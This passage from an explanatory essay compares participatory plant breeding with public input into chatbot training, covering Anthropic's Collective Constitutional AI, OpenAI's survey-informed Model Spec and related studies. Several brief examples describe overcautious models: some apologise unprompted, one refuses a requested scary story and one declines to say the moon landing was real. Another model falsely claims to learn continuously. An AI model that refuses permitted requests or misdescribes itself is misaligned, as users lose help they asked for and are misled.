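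The formula assumes equal selection intensity, but a station may also be able to screen more lines than farms can. If a breeder keeps the best 20 lines either way, but can grow 1,000 at the station and only 100 on farms, the station's picks will be about 1.7 times as far above the average as the farms' picks. With r at 0.4, this raises the ratio from 0.57 to 0.98, which makes the two methods almost equal.

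Breeders disagree about how often selecting on farms gives better results. *Plant breeding and farmer participation*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), acknowledges that several scientists dispute the advantage of selecting in the target environment, but criticizes most of them for relying on data from a narrow range of yields. A review, *Decentralized selection and participatory approaches in plant breeding for low-input systems* (Dawson, Murphy and Jones, 2008), describes a wheat program that is harder to reconcile with this advantage. Breeders in that program who weighed performance under both irrigation and drought made faster progress under drought than those who selected under drought alone, although the genetic correlation between the two conditions was not clearly different from zero.

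### What the formula implies about participation

The formula has no term for who selects. Atlin, Cooper and Bjørnstad (2001), in *A comparison of formal and participatory breeding approaches using selection theory*, argue that participatory breeding is mainly an attempt to raise r, by evaluating plants on farms and drawing on farmers' skill, while formal breeding is mainly an attempt to raise heritability, with repeated trials in many places. They conclude that participatory breeding is most likely to produce the better variety where yields are low, because r tends to be low or negative there. This is a prediction from idealized versions of both methods. It also suggests that in a well-watered valley where the farms resemble the station, farmers' selection may do little for yield, even if it changes other traits.

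Farmers may be able to raise r (how closely the measure used for selection follows performance on farms) without leaving the station, as the Rwandan bean experts perhaps did by looking beyond yield. Ceccarelli notes that the formula also applies when breeders select for one trait to improve another, so a farmer's score can take the place of station yield. The score will be the better guide if r multiplied by h (how repeatable the measure is) is higher for the score than for station yield.

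Involving farmers may be what lets breeders select in many places. A breeder with the budget for one station cannot run a full trial in every village, and Dawson and colleagues argue that farmers' labor and expertise make up the shortfall. Participation would then have contributed to the improvement even if the farmers chose exactly what the breeder would have chosen. But breeders can also decentralize without involving farmers. Ceccarelli says the best evidence that decentralization pays for itself is that Australian programs kept selecting in many places even after privatization.

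### The trial on 1,165 Ethiopian farms

*Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of predicting which durum wheats would do well in Ethiopian farmers' fields. For the station method, the researchers grew 400 wheats at two stations. Technicians weighed the grain, 60 farmers scored the plots from 1 to 5, and a statistical model estimated each wheat's performance from its DNA.

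For the farm method, 1,165 farmers each grew four wheats, three traditional and one modern, on small plots they managed themselves. At the end of the season each farmer ranked the four from best to worst, and technicians weighed the grain. The researchers fitted a different statistical model to these results and tested it on a season not used in the fitting.

They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

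| Season | Farms | Appreciation: station method | Appreciation: farm method | Yield: station method | Yield: farm method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 179 | 0.134 | 0.270 | −0.012 | 0.160 |
| 2014 | 651 | 0.105 | 0.276 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| 2015 | 335 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Combined | 1,165 | 0.141 | 0.251 | 0.046 | 0.109 |

Accuracy, as measured by tau, roughly doubled from a low base, from 0.141 to 0.251. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of wheat pairs put in the right order rose from 57 to 63 percent. For yield, the shares were 52 and 55 percent. In 2014, the season with more than half the farms, the two methods predicted yield equally badly.

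Farmers scored the wheat in both methods, so the gain does not measure what participation adds. Nor does it isolate the effect of place, because the methods differed in many other ways. The farm method used many more farmers, who ranked four wheats at the end of the season, whereas the station farmers had rated 400 at flowering time. (The rating scale probably mattered little, since converting the station scores to rankings made no relevant difference.) The farm model also used night temperatures, so it could recommend different wheats for cold and warm farms, while the station model gave one ranking for all of them. The farm model was also trained on data from the same kind of small, farmer-managed plots on which the researchers tested it.

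The researchers tested the effect of sample size by fitting the farm model to fewer plots. With 5 percent of the farm plots, or about 230, its accuracy was 0.162 for appreciation and 0.076 for yield. That was still slightly better than the station method, which had used 1,600 plots a season, but the model had lost about four-fifths of its gain in accuracy for appreciation and half of its gain for yield. An organizer who copied the design with 60 farms should not expect accuracy to double.

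A comparison within the station method gives better evidence for the effect of place. Its yield measurements predicted the next season's yields with an accuracy of up to 0.248 at the same stations, but only 0.046 on farms. The stations and farms were in the same agricultural zone, although some farms had colder nights.

The station results also hint at what farmers contribute when the location stays the same. Their scores at the stations predicted yields on farms better than station yields did. The scores were more repeatable, with a broad-sense heritability of 0.78, compared with 0.55 and 0.42 for yield in the two seasons. That may be partly because each score averaged many people's opinions. No panel of breeders took part, so it is unknown whether one would have done as well.

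### Testing a chatbot alone and with people

In most tests of language models, the tester gives the model a complete, carefully worded question and marks its answer. But people who use a chatbot may leave out a detail, ask something slightly different or disbelieve a correct reply.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from a standard test. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, each answered every question 50 times without human help. Paid participants then answered the questions with help from one of the models. They could write to it however they liked, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer.

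When the models answered alone, GPT-4o beat the smaller one by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and to 5 if they first tried the question themselves. The model's accuracy on a question also poorly predicted how people did on it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, compared with the 0.88 to 0.94 the researchers would have expected if people with the chatbot had performed just like the chatbot alone.

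Only 34 percent of the conversations resembled the standard test, with the person copying the question almost exactly, getting an answer and submitting it. Chang and colleagues looked closely at conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o had always answered correctly on its own. In 36 percent of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person did not use it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but ambiguous question. People also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially the weaker model's, which helps explain why the gap between the models narrowed.

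The correlation of 0.45 is across questions, so it doesn't estimate r in the breeding formula, which is across candidates. Two models are too few to show whether models that do better alone generally help people more. GPT-4o was more accurate in both settings, but a company choosing between the two models might have decided that a lead of 5 points was not worth the cost of the larger one.

Later studies disagree about whether people using a model do better or worse than the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did better with leading models than without them, but the models alone often did better still. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people using an assistant that looked up documents beat the assistant working alone with its basic search method, at all three model sizes. When that method failed, people tried something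 else. The tasks differ too much to show which result is more typical.

In the experiment with the document assistant, users rated the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, highest for helpfulness, usability and reliability, but they did not answer significantly more questions correctly with it than with the 8-billion-parameter version. Even when people have used a system for a real task, their ratings may not show which version helped them most, so an organizer should record both how well they did and what they preferred.

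Much of the evidence on health chatbots comes from neither kind of test. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's own accounts of what they thought and did, with some checks of the chatbots' answers. Studies of whether people would follow the advice mostly measured intentions. A clinic would have to watch some of its patients use the system to learn whether they will mention the important symptom or go to the emergency room when told to.

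The same problem arises when people's ratings train a model. If the raters only read the answers, training makes the answers more helpful to users only to the extent that higher-rated answers are also more helpful. This is probably largely true for the tone of a condolence message, since the recipient will mostly just read it. It may not be true for advice about chest pain, because a rater who sees a complete description of the symptoms has no reason to reward a chatbot for asking about a missing one.

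Having people judge answers in real use also has drawbacks. A rater can compare dozens of answers in the time it takes a patient to describe a problem, follow the advice and find out whether it worked. The outcome will also depend on much besides the chatbot. As on the farm, judgments made in use may be more relevant but less precise. An organizer could use quick ratings for most questions and save the slower trials for tasks where people must supply information or act on the answer.

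### Selection needs candidates that differ

Since S = iσ, we can also write the response to selection as R = i × h² × σ. If the candidates vary half as much in a trait and its heritability stays the same, selection changes the trait half as much, and if they do not vary at all, selection cannot change it.

The setting affects which differences people can see. Dawson and colleagues describe cereal lines that suit very dry farms but would look like failures at a station. With plenty of water, they grow tall on soft stems, which breeders usually avoid because such plants fall over. In a drought, they stay short and upright, and their straw remains soft enough for livestock to eat. A breeder who selected only at the station would probably discard them before a farmer saw them.

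People can easily mistake the effect of having different candidates for the effect of judging them in a different place. Dawson and colleagues cite Ceccarelli's calculation that selecting barley directly under farmers' conditions was 28 times as effective as selecting it under high-yielding conditions. But the first program used local barley and the second used barley from elsewhere, so the figure combines the effects of the growing conditions and the type of barley.

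Ceccarelli reports that most public breeding programs run several rounds of selection at stations and then test relatively few lines on farms. FAO calls this decentralized testing and reserves "decentralized breeding" for programs that also select in the target environment. The Ethiopian trial was similarly limited, because its 38 traditional wheats came from the 400 that an earlier group of farmers had evaluated at the stations. Station results poorly predicted farm results, so some of the wheats that would have suited the 1,165 farmers best may never have reached them.

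### Twenty-one chatbots with similar values

People who rate chatbot answers can have even less to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, raters will usually compare two secular replies, and nobody can tell from their choices whether they would have preferred one that draws on their faith.

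The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. The answers differed along one of several dimensions of values. The researchers concentrated on two from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. The other contrasts self-expression, or individual autonomy, with survival, meaning economic and physical security. For each request, two answers favored opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama's default.

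In every country, people's choices varied widely, but the average was close to balanced. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, almost all the models favored secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, so each score rested on about seven choices. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three prepared answers, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Random variation cannot explain why nearly all the models were on the same side of the average person, but the 41 percent figure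 is less certain than a sample of 15,000 suggests.

Preference data usually come from asking a model for several answers to the same request, with some randomness in its choice of words. For these requests, only 15 percent of sets of four such answers contained at least one that favored traditional values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values. When the requests were in French, Italian or Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some of them gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

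As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The instruction did not name any particular values.

| Value | Sets of four with at least one such answer, ordinary sampling | The same, with the new instruction |
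|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

To test whether this affects training, the researchers took the requests from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary ones from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that Llama wrote under the new instruction. A GPT-4o judge then chose the answer that better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices.

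Models trained using either set of ordinary answers beat the original in close to half of comparisons, about what chance would produce. Models trained using answers from a single model instructed to vary them won roughly 70 to 90 percent, so this instruction improved training more than drawing ordinary answers from 21 models did.

The same AI judge made the choices and marked the results, so the win rates do not show that people would have noticed the improvement. But it judged all three sets, and it consistently favored the value it was assigned. If a rater that consistent could hardly change a model by choosing among ordinary answers, a varied panel of people would probably struggle too. An organizer who recruits more kinds of people but shows them the usual answers may conclude that they all want much the same thing.

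Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message in each conversation, the method produced three answers and the fourth was Llama's default. Raters wrote the later messages themselves, which brought the task closer to ordinary use. They also explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons, which let the organizers learn of some wishes that none of the four answers met.

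Asking for variety creates its own problems. A model told to represent diverse values may insert them where they don't belong, which seems to have produced the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that Community Alignment's raters disliked. Whoever writes the instruction also influences which differences raters will see. When the instruction asked for "diverse values", 40 percent of sets still lacked a traditional answer, and the same instruction might not help a patient who wants shorter sentences or a bus route to the clinic.

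### How the starting model limits the result

The starting model also limits what training can do with people's choices. In idealized training, a reward advantage of 1 for one kind of answer multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. That can raise the share of religious replies to 96 percent if the starting model gives one in every 1,000 answers, but to only 2 percent if it gives one in a million.

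Real training may fall well short of this, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model writes. If developers generate eight replies to each request and one reply in 1,000 is religious, fewer than 1 percent of requests will produce any religious reply to reward. Sample answers from Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this limit. Models trained on ordinary candidates barely moved from their default behavior, while those trained on varied candidates clearly moved away from it.

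Llama could already write traditional answers, since it produced the varied set when prompted. A developer can therefore get them by changing the instruction, which is easier than finding a new parent and making another cross, as a breeder must when a useful gene is missing. This works only for answers the model is able to write. If it can't describe how a particular clinic works, or writes poorly in the patients' language, the patients and staff may have to write some of the candidate answers themselves.

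Before recruiting a panel, an organizer can ask a few affected users what they would want from an answer, then count how many sets of candidate answers include at least one that provides it. If only 15 percent do, as with traditional values in the ordinary sets, people who want it will have nothing to pick in the other 85 percent. The organizer would then do better to spend the next part of the budget on different answers than on more raters.

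## How public input reaches a trained model, and where it is lost

*Collaborative and consultative participatory plant breeding of rice for the rainfed uplands* (Virk, Singh and colleagues, 2003) describes a program in eastern India that used farmers' choices directly in breeding rice, through two methods. In the collaborative method, farmers grew the offspring of a cross in their own fields, while the plants still varied genetically, and selected among them. In the consultative method, researchers grew the plants on their own plots and farmers came to choose among them. The collaborative work produced the released variety Ashoka 200F, and the consultative work produced Ashoka 228. Both yielded significantly more than the comparison varieties in research trials and in farmers' fields.

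Both varieties came from a single cross between Kalinga III, which farmers in western India had adopted, and a variety called IR64. Their advantage over older rice may come as much from that cross as from the farmers' involvement, and one variety from each method is not enough to show which method is better. Still, farmers' choices affected the resulting rice even when researchers kept control of the plots.

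With either method, the program could sow seed from the plants that farmers had picked. A member of the public who suggests a rule for a chatbot depends on many more people to accept the suggestion, combine it with others, reword it, turn it into training data and decide how much that data should count. The suggestion can change or disappear at any of these steps.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 rules

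In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) is unusually open about the organizers' decisions.

| Step | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
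| Recruiting | Anthropic and CIP | About 1,000 adults who already followed AI |
| Giving examples | Anthropic and CIP | 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own rules |
| Proposing and voting | Participants | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes |
| Moderating | CIP | 275 statements left |
| Setting a cutoff | Researchers from both | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas left |
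| Merging and rewording | Researchers from both | 75 rules |
| Training | Anthropic | One model |

The organizers sought a sample that resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In pilots without this screening, many people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The screening solved that problem by excluding people who paid no attention to AI in 2023, some of whom would later deal with it at work or at a clinic.

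CIP removed about three-quarters of the statements in moderation. It cut those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Because some were duplicates, the share of distinct ideas lost was probably much smaller. CIP also cut statements about what the product could do rather than what values it should follow, such as one participant's request that the AI use the latest available information. A user might care more about that than about most of the rules that were kept.

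Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement with a simple formula:

consensus = share of the first group that agreed × share of the second group that agreed

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be kept. If everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement but only 70 percent of the smaller group did, it would score 0.70 and be dropped, although 89 percent of all participants supported it.

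*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is too harsh about the two opinion groups, since either could block a statement the other wanted, but it is fairer about people who did not form a group of their own. If screen reader users make up a tenth of each group and all reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and becomes a rule.

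The researchers set the cutoff to match Anthropic's existing rules, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95. Because they had not changed the training method, they thought it was more likely to work on a document of similar length and density. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but they would have included more of the public's ideas if Anthropic's rules had contained more.

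Requiring agreement also removed some of the questions on which a developer most needs guidance. The two groups disagreed about a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and about another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither statement qualified. A chatbot will still meet cases where those values conflict, and how it handles them will depend on the rest of its training.

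### How merging and rewording changed the rules

The researchers combined similar statements so that an idea would not gain influence just because several people had proposed it independently. Ten statements about objectivity became four rules. Anthropic's own document kept its repetitions and used the word "harmless" six times. If training draws a rule at random for each comparison, as Anthropic's original method did, an idea that appears in six rules is used more often than an idea that appears in one. The researchers debated whether to keep the duplicates and were unsure they had decided correctly.

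The researchers then had to turn each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Many answers can meet the original standard, but the new instruction always favors more respect over less. A rule against being scary likewise became "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the finished model declined, while a model trained on the company's rules wrote one. Whoever proposed the original statement may only have wanted a chatbot that didn't frighten people who hadn't asked for something scary.

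Another public rule favored answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on that rule replied enthusiastically that it was designed to learn continuously, while the model trained on the company's rules correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. People wanted the system to improve, but the rule apparently trained the model to describe itself as improving.

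Participants voted on the original statements, not on the 75 reworded rules. They voted on an average of only 34 statements each, so few could have judged the set as a whole. An organizer could catch many errors in the rewording with little effort by showing a few dozen participants each reworded rule with an answer it favors and one it rejects.

### Decisions during training

Anthropic trained one small model on the public rules and another on Anthropic's own rules, keeping everything else the same. For each prompt, a grader model chose whichever of two answers better followed a rule. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, which it later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public rules had little to do with those prompts. A rule about adapting to people with disabilities cannot affect training if none of the prompts leads to answers that differ in that respect.

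The first versions of both models were annoying and unhelpful because training gave too much weight to avoiding harm. One responded to "hey" by apologizing for earlier harmful replies. Anthropic reduced that weight after checking the results with human evaluators, and found that it mattered far more than expected. The public had written rules about both helpfulness and harm, but had no say in how to weigh one against the other.

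An outside group would have found it hard to check these steps by repeating them. Anthropic's team doubted that they could have trained the models without working closely with the method's original developers.

### Two sets of rules, two slightly different models

The two sets of rules shared roughly half of their concepts and values. The public rules put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and they encouraged good behavior more often than they warned against bad behavior.

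The two models were equally capable on standard tests. The model trained on public rules scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 percent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 percent for the model trained on company rules. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful. In the final figures, the company-rules model had a barely significant lead in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

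The models differed more consistently in bias. The researchers asked them questions that didn't include enough information to answer, then checked whether they fell back on stereotypes. The public-rules model relied on stereotypes less in all nine categories, with the largest improvements in disability and physical appearance. CIP called the project a success partly for this reason, while Anthropic described the difference in bias as clear but small.

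The public-rules model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less similar to those of every American political group than the other model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It gave fuller answers on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings happened, while the other model responded that it had no view. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show how the answers can differ but not how often an ordinary user would notice.

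### Whether public authorship made the difference

The experiment shows that changing the rules changed the model, but the two documents differed in subject matter as well as authorship. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both in full. About a quarter of the company's 58 rules concern an AI's desires, its identity or the danger it might pose to humanity. Only a handful of the 75 public rules do, whereas at least ten call for accuracy or impartiality. A model trained on the public document was therefore trained much more often to choose factual, even-handed answers.

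That emphasis probably reflects what participants cared about, since so many of them proposed rules about objectivity. But the model might have improved just as much if company staff had written ten such rules themselves. The public rules were also shorter and less repetitive. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which specific rules controlled finer details of a model's behavior than general ones did, so wording can affect behavior no matter who writes the rules. The paper also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows each rule in its constitution.

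Training three more models would help considerably to separate these explanations. The first would be trained on the company's rules, rewritten in the style of the public ones, with each idea appearing once. If bias fell by the same amount, the style would explain the improvement. The second would be trained on rules from another sample of 1,000 Americans, to test whether the public's emphasis is stable. The third would repeat the original public training with a different random starting point, because a small difference between two single models could be partly due to chance.

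The public contributed rules that staff had not written, even if they could have. The company's document opposed discrimination but did not mention accessibility for disabled people. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a rule on respect for people with disabilities, taken from this research. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence, and the company decided which part of it to use. As for authority, the participants had been told that their votes would help instruct an AI chatbot, but most of their rules went only into an experimental model.

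### From 1,000 people's rankings to OpenAI's rules

The participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings and rated possible criteria for a good answer. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, based on the February 2025 version of its rules, the *Model Spec* (2025). A language model wrote most of the answers to represent different opinions, which avoided some of the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found in ordinary sets of answers.

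OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure doesn't directly measure how much of the public agrees with the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings might have matched people's on many of these answers without any rules. If they matched 75 percent of the time without the Spec, the Spec would account for little of the agreement. Ranking the answers again without the Spec, and then with a deliberately altered one, would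 show how much the rules contribute.

Where people and the ranking model disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the rules in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed a change, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported it. In the other, a model found patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept the ones that brought its rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group of participants.

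Neither method included checking the results with the participants. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, noting that the final proposals may not match what people meant. Someone who ranks a blunt answer to one question above a cautious one may not support a general rule favoring bluntness. A researcher or a model had to infer how far each preference extended, and only the participants could have confirmed whether the inference was right.

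### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not reveal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, identifies three outcomes:

| Subject | Decision | Reason |
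|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Allowed, as a clarification | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, despite substantial support | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite support | It needed more research and product work |

OpenAI uses "clarification" for a change that fits the existing principles but makes them easier to understand, and "change-of-principles" for cases where participants wanted something the principles did not support. If the outcomes in the table are typical, the survey improved the wording of the rules but did not change the company's objective.

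OpenAI may have been right to refuse. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a person who sees a single tailored message has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. The company could have raised this with the participants and asked them again. Some might have changed their minds, which would have given the refusal a better basis. If most had not, OpenAI would have known it was overruling an informed opinion.

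Later versions of the rules are consistent with the refusal. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. But comparing versions can show only whether a rule changed, not whether the survey was the cause. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), updates also follow from internal testing, new products and changes in safety policy. Any employee can propose an update, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

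OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) warned that not every update would get its own announcement, so outsiders who want to follow an idea must do much of the work themselves. Around the same time, OpenAI reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications". Nobody can check that claim without a list of the modifications and the responses that led to them.

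A suggestion that gets into the rules may still not change the model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and says that training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the rules. A participant whose suggestion OpenAI adopted would need test results from before and after the next model's training to know whether it affected the chatbot.

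### From 15,000 criteria to four per prompt

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released the criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had rated and written. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants scored six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models filtered out criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts.

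Participants never saw the criteria that others added, so only the author rated each one. A wish that hundreds of people might have shared, but that only one thought to write down, looks like one person's opinion. The scoring formula reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters scores twice as high as one with a single rater and the same average.

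A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four criteria per prompt, selected for high ratings and compatibility with each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither preference. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

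They then tested the criteria on new answers that 982 people ranked. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its pairwise orderings. The short list did as well as the full one on both measures.

That last result is not enough reason to discard the longer list, because a minority's criteria have little effect on the average choice, and losing them will hardly reduce the accuracy of predictions about the average. To find out what the short list loses, a researcher would have to measure how well it predicts the choices of the people whose criteria it dropped.

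Hitzig and colleagues offer the data mainly for diagnosing how models behave, and they show that it reveals differences among OpenAI's own models.

### When people's priorities are the decision rule

A 2019 project, WeBuildAI, connected people's input much more directly to the system's behavior. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food rescue organization in Pittsburgh, whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to groups that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which group receives each donation. Choosing a nearby group saves the volunteer a long drive, but a group farther away may serve a poorer neighborhood.

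Donors, volunteers, recipient groups and staff each built a simple model of their own priorities, mostly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings by Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. The weights participants gave to distance, poverty and other factors therefore directly determined the recommendations.

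When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it favored recipients in poorer areas with less access to food more than the staff's actual decisions had, without sacrificing efficiency. Although this result comes from a simulation, it is better evidence of a changed outcome than a survey of opinions would be. It does not isolate the effect of participation, because an algorithm also replaced human dispatchers. Even an algorithm built from the staff's priorities alone might have spread the food more evenly, since it would consider every recipient each time, while a busy dispatcher might call the same few. Comparing the algorithm's results using only the staff's models with its results using everyone's would separate the two effects.

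The approach works well for a decision with a short list of measurable factors. Participants could look at their own weights and object to any that seemed wrong. A chatbot's behavior can't be reduced to eight or ten numbers, so its developers need rules, ratings and other intermediate steps, and input can be lost at each of them.

### Participation seldom happens during training

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 participatory AI projects from around the world and recorded the stages at which people took part. Many involved people at more than one stage.

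| Stage | Projects | Share of all 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. It draws mainly on English and German web sources and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects. It excludes projects without a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so ordinary paid rating of chatbot answers doesn't count. That exclusion may explain why only six of the projects appear as public consultations, whereas most of the breeding projects that Weltzien and colleagues counted were consultative, with farmers only giving advice.

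Participants may have had considerable influence despite the low figures for training. Like farmers who help set breeding goals, people who help define the problem for an AI project may persuade the developers to build something different, or nothing at all. But if they then leave, they depend on the developers to choose data and a training target that match what they asked for. An organizer who can hold only two meetings might schedule one at the start and the other after the first trained model is ready, so that the same people can check whether it does what they asked for.

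### Recording what happened to each contribution

Most projects keep too few records for anyone to trace a contribution from beginning to end. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined public documents from four urban planning projects that used AI, one of which had collected more than 42,000 annotations of images of public spaces. The projects mostly described participation in narrative form and often left implicit which contribution led to which change in the system. They may have kept better records privately, but residents and auditors could not use those.

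Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger", a permanent record that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test of that change. Suppose a patient complains that a clinic's chatbot writes hard-to-follow letters. The ledger would number the complaint and link it to, for example, a new instruction to use short sentences. It would also store a set of requests and the results from before and after the change. When the clinic installs a new model, staff would run the same requests again to check whether the letters have become hard to follow again, before another patient has to complain.

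The ledger would also record how the organizers recruited people, what they paid them and how they may reuse the contributions. Two other features would give participants some power. "Capability vouchers" would let authorized community representatives restrict or pause a function of the system, within limits the organization has accepted in advance. "Participation credits" would pay people when tests they contributed remain useful. The vouchers are more important for changing an objective, because a record of ignored advice does not oblige anybody to follow it. They would also be the hardest feature for a company to accept.

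So far Mushkani has checked that the records fit the proposed format and has designed an evaluation, but has not tested the ledger in a working system. The ledger suits rules, complaints and test cases better than ratings. A developer could not isolate the effect of one rating among 27,000, so the ledger would have to treat a whole group's ratings as one contribution, and developers would have to compare models trained with and without them. For a large model, that comparison may cost too much to run often.

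A ledger that lists only successful changes would also make the process look better than it was and could help with what critics call participation-washing. Anthropic and OpenAI both published much of their raw data, which lets outsiders look for what the companies left out, but neither traced individual suggestions through to the trained model. An organizer can do this on a small scale, without special software, by drawing 30 contributions at random before moderation begins, following each one until it changes the system's behavior or somebody drops it, and recording who dropped it and why. If moderation stops most of them, the organizer should review the moderation criteria before recruiting more people.

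## How to check that the changed objective is a better one

Organizers who trace users' contributions through training may find that users changed the chatbot but made it worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to the rewards that trained ChatGPT and withdrew the resulting model within days.

A changed objective is better if it improves outcomes that participants endorse after experience and that nobody used for selection. If a model was trained on users' ratings, higher ratings are weak evidence that it improved, just as farmers' approval is weak evidence for plants that the farmers picked. Participants need to judge the outcomes after experience because people may regret advice once they have followed it. The outcomes must also include effects on people who did not take part. OpenAI cited a risk of this kind, the targeting of individuals on a large scale, when it refused to allow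 tailored political content.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

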